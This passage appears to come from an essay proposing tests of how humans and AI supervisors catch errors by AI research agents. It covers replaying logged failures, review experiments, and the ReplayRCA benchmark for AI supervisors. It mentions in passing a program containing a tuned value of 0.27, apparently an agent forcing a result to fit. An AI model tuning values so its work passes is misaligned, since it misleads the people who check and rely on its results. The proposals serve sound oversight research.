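The easiest useful test would replay logged failures with new models. Nguyen published the cosmology project's code history, so researchers could restore the program to its state at session 24, just before the 33 wasted sessions, and let several models continue under the same protocol. If newer models chose the right branch of CLASS-PT without help, greater capability could have prevented the project's most wasteful failure. However, the solution is now public, so a new model may have seen it in training. Failures from unpublished projects would give a cleaner test, which is a good reason for laboratories to save their agents' files and transcripts.

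Another option is to vary only the final review. Researchers could collect finished work from two models and give it to experts and outsiders, each with or without a detailed protocol. They could include the version of Nguyen's program that contained the tuned value of 0.27, and count how many reviewers in each group question it. Each reviewer would need hours instead of weeks. The experiment would measure how well reviewers catch errors and how much sound work they reject, but not the benefit of stopping a bad design early.

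AI supervisors could also help researchers choose which protocols to test on people. *ReplayRCA* (2026) measures how much AI supervisors help other agents during a task, with a penalty for false alarms. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, scored 27.5, too close to tell which was better. The study also checked whether the supervisors were just recognising the style of the weaker agents. They did not seem to be, since they raised false alarms in 8% of cases where a weaker agent had succeeded, compared with 18% for the agent that succeeded most often. A study with human supervisors would need a similar check, because people who recognise a model may relax or tighten their standards before reading its work.
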